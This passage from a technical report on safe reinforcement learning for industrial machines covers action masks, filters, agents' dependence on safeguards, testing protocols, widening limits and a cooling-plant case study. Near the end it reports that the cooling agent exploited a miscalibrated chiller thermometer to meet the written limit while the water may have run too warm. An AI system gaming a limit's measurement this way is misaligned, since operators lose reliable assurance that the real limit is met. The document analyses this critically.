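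With the mask on, each of the four agents won between 906 and 925 games, so how they had trained made little difference.

The safeguard can also be phased out during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports that an agent relies too much on a mask that is removed suddenly, and recommends applying the mask with a probability that falls over time. In *Guided by Guardrails* (2025), an agent with a permanent filter learned to reach its goal but not to avoid obstacles. An agent whose filter was phased out learned the same behaviour at first, but then learned to avoid obstacles too, and by the end the filter almost never intervened. Phasing out the safeguard works because it lets the agent make some mistakes, so it belongs in a simulator or behind limits much stricter than necessary.

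### What masked training leaves out

Zabounidis and colleagues explain why an agent that plays very well with a mask can fail without one. They describe two problems, one in agents trained without a mask and one in agents trained with it.

Without a mask, training can suppress an action long before the agent needs it. In Craftax, descending is useful only on a staircase, so training lowers its probability everywhere else. Because the network uses the same weights in every state, these updates also make the agent less likely to descend on staircases it has not yet reached. An agent running a cooling plant might similarly learn not to use a standby chiller that is useful only when the main one fails.

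The paper proves a bound on this effect. With $n$ actions that start out equally likely, let $s^*$ be a state the agent has not visited, where action $a$ is valid. After $T$ updates,

$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}, \qquad K_T = \sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} \kappa_\tau$$

where $\kappa_\tau$ is the amount by which update $\tau$ lowers the action's score at $s^*$. In words, the probability starts at $1/n$ and shrinks at least exponentially with the total push against the action. Each push is

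$$\kappa_\tau = \eta\,\phi(s^*)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[c_\tau(s)\,\phi(s)\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\phi(s)$ is the list of numbers the network uses to represent state $s$. The factor $c_\tau(s)$ is the action's current probability in a visited state multiplied by how much worse than average the action is there. The push is therefore strong when the network represents the new state similarly to the visited ones.

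The proof follows from writing out the scores. After $T$ updates the score of $a$ has fallen by $K_T$, so the numerator of the softmax is $e^{-K_T}$. Each update changes the scores by amounts that sum to zero, and the exponentials of $n$ numbers that sum to zero add up to at least $n$, so the denominator is at least $n$.

Craftax has 43 actions, so each starts with a probability of 0.023, and a total push of 5.5 is enough to reduce that to 0.0001. The measured probability of descending on a staircase fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed under 0.01 for more than 100 million. It recovered only once the agent reached staircases often enough to relearn the action.

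A common precaution is an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the agent's choices varied. The paper shows that this gives the probability a floor of $\exp\left(-r_{\max}/(\beta(1-\gamma))\right)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\beta$ is the size of the bonus. With illustrative values of $r_{\max} = 1$, $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the floor is $e^{-10{,}000}$, which is too small to offer any protection.

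A mask prevents suppression because forbidden actions receive no update. But because the mask already excludes invalid actions at every step, training doesn't reward the network for telling a staircase from a corridor. Zabounidis and colleagues compared the network's representations of states where an action was valid with those of states where it was not, and the correlation stayed at about 0.8 or above throughout masked training. When they removed the masks, the largest network's score fell from 45.6 to −0.9. Huang and Ontañón's agents kept more of their skill without masks, so the size of the loss depends on the game.

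The remedy is the validity classifier described earlier, which reduced the correlation to about 0.4. Zabounidis and colleagues report a 2% loss in score, comparing 43.2 with predicted masks to 43.9 for an agent trained without masks. The same network scored 48.8 with true masks, and the loss relative to that score is about 11%.

The theorem assumes that the representation is fixed and that scores depend on it linearly, which is only roughly true of a real network. All the tests were in games, with four seeds each and an exact rule for which actions were valid. On a real machine, the classifier would have to learn from a cautious safety test, and it would learn that test's mistakes too. Still, the collapse to −0.9 is a good reason to test any masked agent without its mask before trusting it to run that way.

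### When dependence is acceptable

An agent's dependence on its safeguard does little harm if the safeguard is permanent and reliable. Wu and colleagues, for example, deliberately keep the training filter on the finished robot. Penalizing the agent during training to make it independent of the filter would bring little benefit here and might reduce its performance somewhat.

How reliable a safeguard must be depends on what the agent does without it. Suppose the safeguard fails at random on one step in 10,000. An agent that breaks a limit on 67% of unguarded steps will then commit about 67 violations per million steps, while one that does so on 0.2% will commit about one per five million. Real failures usually last longer than one step, which gives an agent that depends on its safeguard time to go far beyond the limit.

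An agent that depends on its filter is dangerous if the filter crashes and the agent's raw commands go straight to the motors. Engineers can reduce this risk by passing control to the contingency controller when the filter crashes, so the agent never runs unguarded. This doesn't help if the filter keeps running with a wrong model or a faulty sensor, because nothing signals that it has failed.

Dependence is also a problem when a policy moves to a machine without the same safeguard. *HULK* (2026), which trains humanoids to push and carry heavy objects, removes its filter after training. It rightly states that the policy does not inherit the filter's theoretical guarantee. The same is true of every agent that passes an on-and-off test. A 92.7% success rate without a filter is good evidence of learning but still poor for safety. Independence therefore makes a safeguard's failure less worrying,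 but it does not justify removing the safeguard.

Changed limits are less dangerous if the safeguard has the new values. When the temperature limit for a hall drops from 27 °C to 25 °C, the safeguard enforces the new limit immediately. But an agent that depends on the safeguard keeps steering towards 27 °C, so the safeguard has to intervene often, and the return falls until engineers retrain the agent.

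### A test protocol for simulation

Engineers should run these tests in a simulator, because a dependent agent can damage real equipment within seconds with the safeguard off. On hardware, they can leave the safeguard on and log how often it changes the agent's proposed action. This count understates the danger, because each correction returns the machine to a safe state before the agent proposes its next action.

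1. Train at least ten seeds of the agent. If a third of seeds lead to dependence, a test of one agent misses it two times in three, a test of five misses it 13% of the time, and a test of ten less than 2%. Train control groups without a safeguard as well, with and without a penalty for violations.
2. Stop all learning, then run every agent from the same starting states with the safeguard on and with it off. *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) evaluated its agents during training only in the configuration they were trained in, which cannot reveal dependence.
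3. Include starts near the limits. A trained agent may rarely go there on its own, so ordinary starts can miss the problem. The starts must still be recoverable, because a violation that no action could have prevented says nothing about the agent.
4. Add some starts slightly outside the limits where the simulated machine can still recover, such as a hall at 27.5 °C. An agent that has never been allowed to violate a limit has never seen these states, and it may make them worse.
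5. Switch the safeguard off partway through some runs. This is closer to a real failure than starting without it.
6. Record success, return and the size of each violation, separately for every seed. Count violations for each constraint, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend, because a total can hide one that fails constantly.
7. Log the intervention rate throughout training. A mask has nothing to intervene on, so log the total probability that the network would give to forbidden actions if the mask were absent.

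Violations should be counted per step, not per episode. In the 2D docking study, agents trained on executed actions had 18 violations per episode without their takeover safeguard, compared with 155 for the unpenalised agents. But their episodes lasted only 18 steps, so they exceeded the limit on almost every step.

The number of runs also limits what a clean result can prove. If an agent finishes 100 independent runs without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 3% of runs, at 95% confidence.

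### Reading the results

| Result | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Same success and few violations in both tests | No dependence in the conditions tested | Keep the safeguard and repeat the test after any retraining |
| Same success, but many more violations with the safeguard off | The agent can do the task but relies on the safeguard for safety | Penalise interventions, or treat the safeguard as essential |
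| Success and safety both fall | The agent relies on the safeguard for the task as well | Retrain, or make sure the agent never runs without it |
| Poor success in both tests | The agent has not learned the task | Fix the reward or the training before testing for dependence |
| A few seeds fail badly and the rest do well | Chance decides which agents become dependent | Pick from the good seeds, then test the choice from new starting states |
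| Unpenalised control agents show the same gap | The reward does not reflect the limit | Add the limit to the reward |

If the intervention rate stays high to the end of training, as with the 108 interventions per docking run, the agent will probably fail when the safeguard is switched off. A rate that falls to zero is a better sign, but the agent may have learned only to stay far from the limit rather than to handle it. Engineers can check this by starting the agent near the limit. If it succeeds from ordinary starts but fails from these, more training on ordinary starts is unlikely to help, and engineers should add starts near the limit to the simulated training runs.

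## Measuring what is lost by learning only from permitted actions

Switching the safeguard off in a simulator reveals whether an agent depends on it, but not how much better the agent could have become with more freedom. Learning only from permitted actions has four possible costs, and engineers can measure each of them:

| Cost | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| The permitted set leaves out good actions | Compare the best return within the permitted set with the best return within the true limits |
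| The agent explores less during training | Count the training steps it needs with and without the safeguard, in a simulator |
| The logs contain nothing from beyond the limit | Work out how wide a range of outcomes the logs leave open there |
| Finding the permitted set takes computation | Add the time spent building the safety test to the time spent on each check |

The limit itself also reduces performance, and no safeguard design can remove that loss. A robot that must stay clear of people will work more slowly than one without that restriction. Grid operators also deliberately leave some capacity unused, such as the reserve they keep under the N-1 rule.

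### When filtering costs nothing in the end

Oh and colleagues proved that a filter need not lower an agent's final performance if it blocks only what it must, although researchers have often assumed otherwise. In every state of the largest control-invariant set, the output $F(s,a)$ of their *perfect filter* $F$ is always in the truly safe set $\mathcal{A}_s(s)$, and the filter passes every truly safe action unchanged.

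With such a filter, the machine stays safe throughout training, and a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges on the filtered one. The finished policy, run through the same filter, achieves the same return as the best policy that never breaks a limit. If training stops short of the best filtered return, the policy's return is below that of the best safe policy by at most the same amount.

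The proof compares two equations for the best achievable value. The first describes an agent that may propose anything but acts through the filter, and the second describes an agent that may choose only truly safe actions:

$$V(s) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \left\{ r(s, F(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \right\}$$

$$V(s) = \max_{b \in \mathcal{A}_s(s)} \left\{ r(s, b) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \right\}$$

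Here $s'$ is the state that follows the executed action. In the four-pump plant, suppose the filter replaces "one pump" with "four pumps" and leaves the other proposals unchanged. Its possible outputs are then two, three and four pumps, which are exactly the safe actions. Both maxima therefore cover the same options, and the two equations are the same. The equation has only one solution, because applying its right-hand side to two different guesses at $V$ multiplies the largest difference between them by at most $\gamma$, so the best values are equal.

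It makes no difference to this result which safe action replaces a forbidden one, although the replacement can affect how quickly the agent learns. The theorem does need several assumptions:

1. The filter permits every truly safe action and no others.
2. Every training run starts inside the largest control-invariant set.
3. The machine's behaviour and the rewards stay the same over time, and the rewards are bounded.
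4. The agent keeps the same filter after training.
5. The learning algorithm converges, which usually requires it to try enough different actions while the filter is on.

Proofs of convergence exist for simple methods, such as Q-learning with a table of values, but generally not for the large neural networks that control robots. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long training will take.

Because engineers can't compute a perfect filter for most machines, Oh and colleagues tested learned filters in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated safety tasks. In one task, a small car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the other, it had to drive fast around a circle without crossing a wall. One filter used a neural network's estimate of safety. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback, and allowed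 the action only if the car could slow almost to a stop.

Across five seeds, the simulation-based filter allowed no violations in either task. The network-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either of two unfiltered comparison methods. On the goal task, filtered agents matched the final return of an ordinary agent whose episodes ended at each violation. On the circle task, the agent with the simulation-based filter learned faster than the ordinary agent and ended with a higher return. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped by removing unproductive runs towards the wall.

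The count of zero violations covers only the training of the task policy, which took 100,000 steps for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle. It excludes any violations during the additional 2 million simulated steps used to train the fallback. The tasks are also a mild test, because the circle lies inside the wall and the shortest route to the goal often misses the pillars. Even a rather over-cautious filter might therefore have reduced performance only slightly.

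### When the filter blocks too much

Real filters usually reject some harmless actions, so their outputs cover only part of the truly safe set. The maximum over those outputs can therefore be lower than the maximum over the whole safe set.

Suppose a mill earns 1 unit per step in slow mode and 3 in fast mode. Switching to fast mode takes one warm-up step that earns nothing. Both modes and the warm-up are safe. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying in slow mode returns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while warming up first returns 0.9 × 30 = 27. If an over-cautious filter blocks the warm-up, the agent can never earn more than 10, however long it trains.

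Blocking one of two equally good actions does not lower the return, so the share of actions that a safeguard permits is a poor guide to how much return is lost. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) compares safeguards by how permissive they are at a required level of safety. That is a sensible way to choose between them, but engineers also need to compare returns.

If there is a good model of the task, an exact solver can find the best return within the true limits. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) compares learning algorithms with such a solver on simulated planning problems. In an inventory problem, the solver achieved a return of 11,266, and the best of five algorithms achieved 7,599, with no violations. Both faced the same limits, so the gap measures how poorly the algorithms learned, not how much return would be lost to an over-cautious safeguard.

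Running the solver again, using the permitted set instead of the true limits, would show how much reward is lost to caution and how much to imperfect learning. If that run earned 9,000, a filtered agent that earned 7,599 would have lost 2,266 to caution and 1,401 to imperfect learning. Such comparisons also have to include violations. In a power-system planning problem, one algorithm scored −19, better than the solver's optimum of −268, but only by breaking the limits on a huge scale.

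### Adding the filter only after training

The theorem requires the agent to train with the filter it will later use. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, measured what an agent loses if it doesn't. Their simulated object had to stay within 1 unit of the centre of a track, but its reward was highest 1.2 units from the centre. The problem had only 60,379 states and nine actions, so they could compute the exact safe set and the best safe policy.

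One method computed the value of each action as if there were no limit, then masked the unsafe ones. Its return was on average 0.301 below that of the best safe policy. A filter that switched to the safest action whenever the preferred one was unsafe lost 0.452. Neither method broke a limit or blocked a safe action. The whole loss came from ranking the safe actions by rewards that the agent could no longer reach, as in the masked Q-learning example.

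Rao and colleagues call these results near-optimal. Their own method, which learns safety and the task together, matched the best safe policy exactly, but only when they gave safety a very large weight. With half that weight, its average loss was 0.541, higher than that of either simple method.

The differences were larger on 11 simulated tasks with neural networks and deliberate disturbances. Adding a learned filter to a task policy that ignored safety got lower returns than the joint method on ten of them. For a one-legged hopper, the filtered policy's return was 1,170, compared with 3,267 for the joint method. The joint method had occasional violations, and its safety guarantee does not extend to neural networks. The comparison apparently did not include a policy trained through the filter, so it doesn't contradict Oh and colleagues.

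### Exploration lost during training

A safeguard can speed up learning, as it did on the circle task, or slow it down by keeping the agent away from useful experience. The effect depends partly on the safeguard's design. Hamilton and colleagues argue that a takeover allows more exploration than a filter does.

How much is lost also depends on how much the safeguard's designers know about the environment. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a safeguard that learns how the environment behaves with one given this information from the start. The second was less conservative, so its agent could generally explore more freely. With some of the more cautious methods of estimating risk, agents still found the goal, but only along narrow paths.

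More data can remove this loss. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on agents that learned from existing logs. With small data sets, the safeguarded agents learned safe but cautious policies with rewards just above zero, though even the worst 1% of their runs did better than the average run without a safeguard. With larger data sets, they performed as well as agents without a safeguard. In the mill example, no amount of training data will help while the filter keeps blocking the warm-up.

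### A machine capped at 80%

A hypothetical machine could run safely at 95% of its rated load, but its safeguard caps it at 80%. The logs cover thousands of hours at three loads:

| Load | Earnings per hour | Bearing temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 61 °C |
| 70% | 70 | 66 °C |
| 80% | 80 | 71 °C |

The logs do not show whether running at 95% load would be profitable or safe. A straight line through these figures predicts earnings of 95 and a bearing temperature of 78.5 °C at that load, below the 86 °C limit. But the logs are equally consistent with a machine whose lubricant breaks down at 85% load, or one that wastes so much material above 80% that it earns less.

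*Off-policy evaluation* uses an old policy's logs to estimate how a new policy would perform. A common method weights each logged action by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the new policy would run at 95% with probability 0.1 and the old policy with probability 0, the weight is 0.1/0, which is undefined. The alternative is to fit a model to the logs and extrapolate. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, point out that this relies on a strong assumption that cannot be verified from the logs.

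Khan and colleagues propose reporting a range instead of a single estimate, calculated from a limit $L$ on how fast the outcome can change. They apply the limit to similar situations rather than similar actions, but the arithmetic is the same for loads. Suppose the bearing temperature can change by at most 2 °C per percentage point of load, and the reading of 71 °C could be off by 1 °C. At 95% load, 15 points higher, the temperature could be anywhere from 70 − 30 = 40 °C to 72 + 30 = 102 °C. If earnings can also change by at most 2 units per point, they could be from 50 to 110. The machine might therefore earn more or less than it does now, and it might overheat.

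Another ten years of logs at 80% would hardly narrow these ranges, but a smaller $L$ would. If $L$ were 0.8 degrees per point, the highest possible temperature would be 84 °C, which is within the limit. The logs cannot establish how fast the temperature changes above 80%, so $L$ has to come from another source.

In the logs, the cap can also appear to cause no loss. The best hours on record are those at 80%, so an agent that always runs at 80% appears to have reached the optimum.

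### Widening a limit with evidence

A simulator lets engineers try 95% without risking the machine. But if they fitted the simulator to the machine's logs, its predictions above 80% are also extrapolations. Better evidence comes from physical equations, the manufacturer's tests, or an identical machine that has already run at 95%.

In staged relaxation, engineers raise the cap a little, watch the machine for a while, then raise it again. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes such a plan for Google's cooling system. The developers first kept the system within a narrow operating range, even though this limited the energy savings, and intended to widen the range as the technology matured.

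Engineers must judge how large to make each stage. As with clean simulation runs, thirty days without a failure show only that the failure rate is at most 9.5% a day, at 95% confidence. Slow damage such as bearing wear may not appear during the trial, and a trial in winter is weak evidence about summer. The benefit may also take time to appear. In the experiments with the adaptive safeguard, updates sometimes lowered the agent's reward until its policy adapted, so engineers who judge a wider limit by its first week may wrongly conclude that it isn't worth having.

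*Safe-set expansion* replaces the judgement about stage size with a calculation. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) adds a new state $s$ to the permitted region if some state $s'$ already in it satisfies

$$l(s') - L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert \ge h$$

where $l(s')$ is a cautious estimate of the safety margin at $s'$, $L$ is the fastest rate at which the margin can change, and $h$ is the smallest acceptable margin. For the capped machine, the margin is the number of degrees below 86 °C, with $h = 0$ and $L = 2$:

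| Highest load tried | Measured temperature | Cautious margin | New cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71 °C | 14 | 87% |
| 87% | 74.5 °C | 10.5 | 92% |
| 92% | 77 °C | 8 | 96% |

Two intermediate stages are therefore enough to permit 95%, which the original logs could not justify. The paper proves by induction that, with high probability, every state added in this way is safe, assuming that the starting region is safe and $L$ is large enough. If the temperature can jump by 5 degrees per point, even the first stage may ruin the bearing. If engineers choose a very large $L$ to be sure, the stages become tiny. Engineers also have to wait at each load until the bearing has finished warming up, and repeat the calculation for vibration and every other limit.

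A state can be safe to visit but impossible to leave safely. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) therefore adds a state to the known region only if the agent can safely reach it and return to that region. The region also can't expand across a dangerous gap. If the machine vibrates badly between 84% and 88% but runs smoothly at 95%, the vibration calculation should stop the expansion near 84%. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) acknowledges this limitation. Finding the safe behaviour on the far side would mean trying behaviour that may be unsafe.

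Another drawback is that many methods expand the safe region before learning the task, so the agent may spend hours mapping loads that nobody needs. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) instead gives the agent a bonus for informative actions while it works on the task. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), methods that expand a safe region with learned models tend to be conservative, and many are difficult to use when the state has many variables. Expansion is more practical for a single cap than for all the joints of a humanoid.

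The people responsible for the machine's safety should approve any wider limit. The team that trains the agent can propose one and supply the evidence, but it has an interest in better performance figures. Gamble and Gao report a similar division of roles for Google's system, in which the data centre operators defined the safety constraints and kept full control of the operating boundaries.

Whoever approves the change should see evidence that was not used to choose the new limit. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes a procedure that constructs a tentative safe region from one data set and accepts it only if it passes a check on another. Engineers should also recalculate the takeover trigger before the new cap takes effect, since a machine at 95% may overheat sooner after a fault. They should keep the old cap available so that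 an operator can restore it at once.

### Learning an unknown mask by trial

Finding the permitted set can take too much computation, as in the earlier example of building design. A design with ten open choices and ten options for each has 10 billion versions. At one second per structural simulation, checking them all would take more than 300 years. Reboul and colleagues therefore have the agent learn the mask by trial.

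They assume that a known list of $d$ numbers, called features, describes each action in each state. The action is valid if a weighted sum of its features is positive, but the agent does not know the weights. Each attempt reveals the exact sum, or score, whether or not the action is valid. An invalid attempt ends the episode, and the agent receives no more reward until the next episode.

Suppose a design change has two features, the units of steel it adds and the storeys it adds. Adding 2 units of steel and 1 storey gives a score of 0.3, so the change is valid. Adding 1 unit and 2 storeys gives −0.3, so that change is invalid. The two scores form a pair of equations:

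$$2u_1 + u_2 = 0.3, \qquad u_1 + 2u_2 = -0.3$$

The solution is $u_1 = 0.3$ and $u_2 = -0.3$. The agent no longer needs a simulation to work out whether every other change is valid. For example, 3 units of steel with 2 storeys scores 0.3 and is valid, while 2 units with 3 storeys scores −0.3 and is not.

*Regret* is the total reward the agent loses compared with one that knew the mask from the start. With $T$ episodes of $H$ steps and a reward of at most 1 per step, Reboul and colleagues give an algorithm whose expected regret is at most

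$$H \min\{T, d\}$$

The algorithm assumes the most favourable mask that fits all the scores so far and follows the best plan under it. If the plan uses only actions already known to be valid, it is as good as the true best plan. Otherwise, the agent tries an uncertain action and gets a new equation. This can happen at most $d$ times, and the agent loses at most one episode's reward each time. The bound depends on the number of features, not the number of possible designs, and regret stops growing once the agent has $d$ independent equations.

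No algorithm can do much better in the worst case, where regret is at least $\frac{H}{4}\min\{T, d-1\}$. The proof uses a choice in which only one option is valid and an agent cannot infer anything about the other options from one option's score. With 100 options, the agent makes 49.5 invalid attempts on average before it finds the valid one. If each episode has ten steps, it loses about 495 units of reward. With $d = 101$, the two formulas give a range of 250 to 1,010.

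Most problems are easier than this, and a second algorithm exploits that by planning where to test. In one example, an agent can test an uncertain option at the start of an episode or follow a safe route and test an equivalent option at the end. In a ten-step episode, a failed test loses 10 units of reward at the start but only 2 at the end. The optimistic algorithm always tests at the start, because its estimate for the untried option is slightly higher than for the safe route. In simulations of 1,000 small random problems, the planning algorithm usually lost less reward, especially when a similar mask from an earlier task had already ruled out many possibilities.

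These bounds are encouraging for planning software, where an invalid attempt wastes some computing time and the program can start again. On the capped machine, an invalid attempt could destroy a bearing, and training might not be able to continue. The planning algorithm doesn't solve this problem, because it minimises lost reward rather than the number of invalid attempts. Real feedback is also less informative than an exact score, because sensors are noisy and a blown fuse shows that the load was too high but not by how much.

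An agent can sometimes learn the mask without attempting an invalid action, because valid actions also have scores. In the building example, adding 3 units of steel and 1 storey is valid and scores 0.6. This score and the score of the first valid change together determine both weights. On a machine, engineers can look for similar measurements, such as the bearing temperature at loads they already know to be safe. They then need to justify assuming that the same pattern continues beyond the limit.

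## A cooling plant run by reinforcement learning, from limits to results

Many older buildings have no simulator of their cooling plant, so an agent has to learn from the plant's own measurements. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team from DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building control systems, trained such an agent at two commercial sites. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

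### The plant and the agent's commands

A chiller plant has two loops of water. Chilled water goes out to the buildings, absorbs heat from the air and comes back warmer. Chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, move that heat into a second loop of condenser water, and cooling towers release it outdoors by evaporation. Cooling the condenser water further takes more power in the towers but less in the chillers, and the best balance changes with the weather and the cooling load.

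A list of fixed rules, called the sequence of operations, normally runs such a plant. The rules decide which machines run and give each one a *setpoint*, a target that its own local controller tries to hold. The agent took over the rules' job and left the local controllers alone. Every five minutes it sent a twelve-part action, with these ranges at one of the sites:

| Part of the action | Range |
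|---|---|
| Water temperature for each of three chillers | 40–52 °F |
| Chillers running their compressors | 0–3 |
| Chillers in free cooling (compressors off) | 0–3 |
| Water temperature in free cooling | 42–52 °F |
| Cooling towers running | 1–3 |
| Cooling tower temperature | 40–100 °F |
| Condenser water flow | 700–5,400 gallons per minute |
| Condenser water pumps | 1–3 |
| Chilled water pumps | 1–3 |
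| Pressure difference in the chilled water loop | 12.5–20 psi |

The reward was minus the energy the plant used in those five minutes. The agent also had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later measurements. Meeting the measurement limits depends on a prediction, and the building managers tolerated small violations of them. Luo and colleagues considered using penalties instead but found it very hard to get anyone to say how large the penalty for a violation should be.

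### How the agent chose an action

The agent used networks, none of them a policy network, that took 50 measurements and the 12 parts of a proposed action as input and predicted 25 numbers. One was the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. The other 24 were the highest or lowest value that each measurement subject to a limit would reach in that time. The team trained ten copies from different starting weights and retrained them every day on the data collected so far, which grew by about 10,000 examples a month.

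Each decision then went as follows:

1. Generate about 100,000 actions that satisfy all the action limits.
2. For each action, calculate the average $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the ten networks' predictions.
3. Discard the action unless $\mu_c + \alpha\sigma_c \le u$ for every measurement $c$ with an upper limit $u$. For a lower limit, the margin works in the other direction.
4. Usually, pick the remaining action with the lowest $\mu_E + \alpha\sigma_E$, where $E$ is energy use.
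5. In 5% of decisions, explore by drawing one of the remaining actions at random, with higher probability for those with a lower $\mu_E - \alpha\sigma_E$.

Luo and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1. Because of the sign change in the last step, uncertainty counts against an action in normal operation and in its favor during exploration.

Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45 °F, about 7 °C, and only four actions are left after the first step. All the numbers here are invented:

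| Action | Peak water temperature, °F | With margin | Power, kW | With margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: chillers at 42 °F | 42.6 ± 0.2 | 42.8 | 520 ± 5 | 525 | Passes |
| B: chillers at 44 °F | 44.3 ± 0.3 | 44.6 | 480 ± 10 | 490 | Passes, chosen |
| C: as B, with colder condenser water | 44.4 ± 0.5 | 44.9 | 470 ± 30 | 500 | Passes |
| D: chillers at 45 °F | 44.8 ± 0.4 | 45.2 | 455 ± 10 | 465 | Discarded |

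Action D needs the least power and its predicted temperature is within the limit, but the margin rules it out. The agent normally picks B. When it explores, it is most likely to pick C, because C could use as little as 440 kW. With the paper's exploration setting of 0.01 and scores in kilowatts, the probabilities are 45% for C, 33% for B and 21% for A.

The agent never tries D, even when exploring, because it picks at random only from actions that have passed. D becomes available only if data from similar actions bring the ten networks' predictions closer together.

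In this report's terms, the first and third steps are action masks. The mask for measurements is learned, and it keeps the plant within its limits only if its predictions are right. The margin allows for disagreement between the ten networks, but they can agree and still be wrong, for instance if they all learned from the same faulty sensor. Even if the spread of their predictions matched the true error exactly and the errors followed a bell curve, an action that only just passed would break the limit about one time in six.

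### Searching the combinations

Seven of the action's twelve parts are continuous. Even with only four possible values for each, combining them with the equipment counts gives about 7 million actions, and the agent had one minute to decide. Luo and colleagues therefore built the actions one part at a time, dropping any value that broke an action limit before adding the next part. They sampled most values close to the current setting, to allow fine adjustments, and a few further away. If more than 100,000 actions remained, the software kept a random selection.

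The 15-minute prediction was too short for deciding whether to switch chillers on or off. To protect the chillers, the limits allowed them to switch at most once every two hours. An action that turned off a chiller could therefore pass the check but leave the plant short of cooling an hour later, when it was too soon to restart the machine. Testing only a robot joint's next position has the same flaw. The team used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers should run, while the learned part chose the other settings. They also kept the order in which chillers took turns out of the agent's control, since it affects wear over several weeks.

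The plant also had two operating modes. In cold weather it could use free cooling, with the compressors off, and some of the action's twelve parts then had no effect. The agent always sent all twelve, and the plant ignored those that didn't apply. Luo and colleagues call this "mode-specific action masking", but the masks described earlier remove options before the agent chooses. Ignoring the unused parts let one agent handle both modes, but it doesn't protect against a harmful setting that does apply.

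### Limits that nobody could meet

The building managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance. Some of the resulting formulas were complicated. One temperature limit combined several measurements and manager-set values in three nested minimum and maximum operations.

Sometimes the limits together ruled out every action the agent could take. In other cases, Luo and colleagues compared the agent's decisions with those of the old rules and found that the rules were taking actions the agent would have chosen if the limits had allowed them. They worked with Trane to find the conflicting limits and relax them.

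The old rule-based controller also broke some of the written limits during the live tests. The agent satisfied most limits about as often as the old controller did, and where both failed, the limit was sometimes too tight. The agent's violation count is therefore hard to interpret without the old controller's count. Comparing the two is also a sensible way to find limits that are too tight, because the plant has already run in the states the old controller produces. The comparison gives no evidence about states the old controller never reached.

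### The building's own checks and the way back

The agent's choice went to the building management system, which ran its own safety checks and could change the action before passing it to the equipment. The system therefore acted as a safety filter behind the agent's masks. Luo and colleagues treated it as part of the environment, so the networks learned from the actions the agent proposed. This is valid only while the filter stays the same. But during the live experiment, engineers changed the software that turned the agent's actions into equipment commands several times, so older data no longer quite matched how the plant responded to those actions.

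The old rules served as the contingency controller. They ran the plant by default, and the agent's commands took effect only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if the agent broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. Trane and the DeepMind team could also each switch the agent off by hand. Only Trane could switch it on again, so this was a latched takeover that required a human decision to release.

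The automatic trigger for broken limits acted after a violation, whereas the server-hall trigger calculated earlier acts in time to prevent one. Acting after a violation is reasonable for limits that mainly protect comfort and allow small violations, but it would not be enough where a single violation damages equipment.

### Getting the networks to learn the effect of an action

The plant's old logs were about ten times larger than the agent's own data, but the rules had nearly always chosen the same settings, so the logs held little evidence about how other settings would perform. Networks trained on them often gave the same prediction for every action. This would have prevented the energy saving and also disabled the limit check, because such a network passes or rejects all the candidate actions together.

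The ordinary prediction error looked good despite the problem, so Luo and colleagues wrote a few dozen tests from engineering knowledge and the plant's records. For example, the network should predict that two chillers use more power than one at a load of 200 tons but less at 800 (a ton is about 3.5 kW of cooling). They decided whether to deploy a new network mainly by how well it did on these tests. It helped to give each group of predictions only the inputs relevant to it and to stop training on the old logs.

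The agent also learned to work around a badly calibrated sensor. The 45 °F limit applied to the main supply thermometer, and one chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher. The agent set that chiller to 47 °F, and the main thermometer then read 45 °F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it did save energy within the written limit. But a difference between two thermometers doesn't show which one is wrong. If the main one read too low, the water was too warm. And if someone recalibrated the chiller's thermometer, the same setpoint would break the limit until the networks learned the new relationship.

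### The alternating-day comparison

Cool weather can reduce energy use whichever controller is running, so the agent and the old rules ran the plant on alternate days for about three months at each site. The analysis left out the first two hours after every handover, when the plant still showed the effects of the previous controller. It then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and loads, and averaged the differences, weighted by how long the plant spent in each set of conditions.

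Suppose, for example, that the rules use 200 kW in mild hours and 500 kW in hot ones, while the agent uses 170 kW and 475 kW. The agent saves 15% in mild hours and 5% in hot ones, which averages to 11% if 60% of all hours are mild. But if 70% of the agent's hours happened to be mild and only 50% of the rules' hours were, comparing their average power use would show a saving of 25%.

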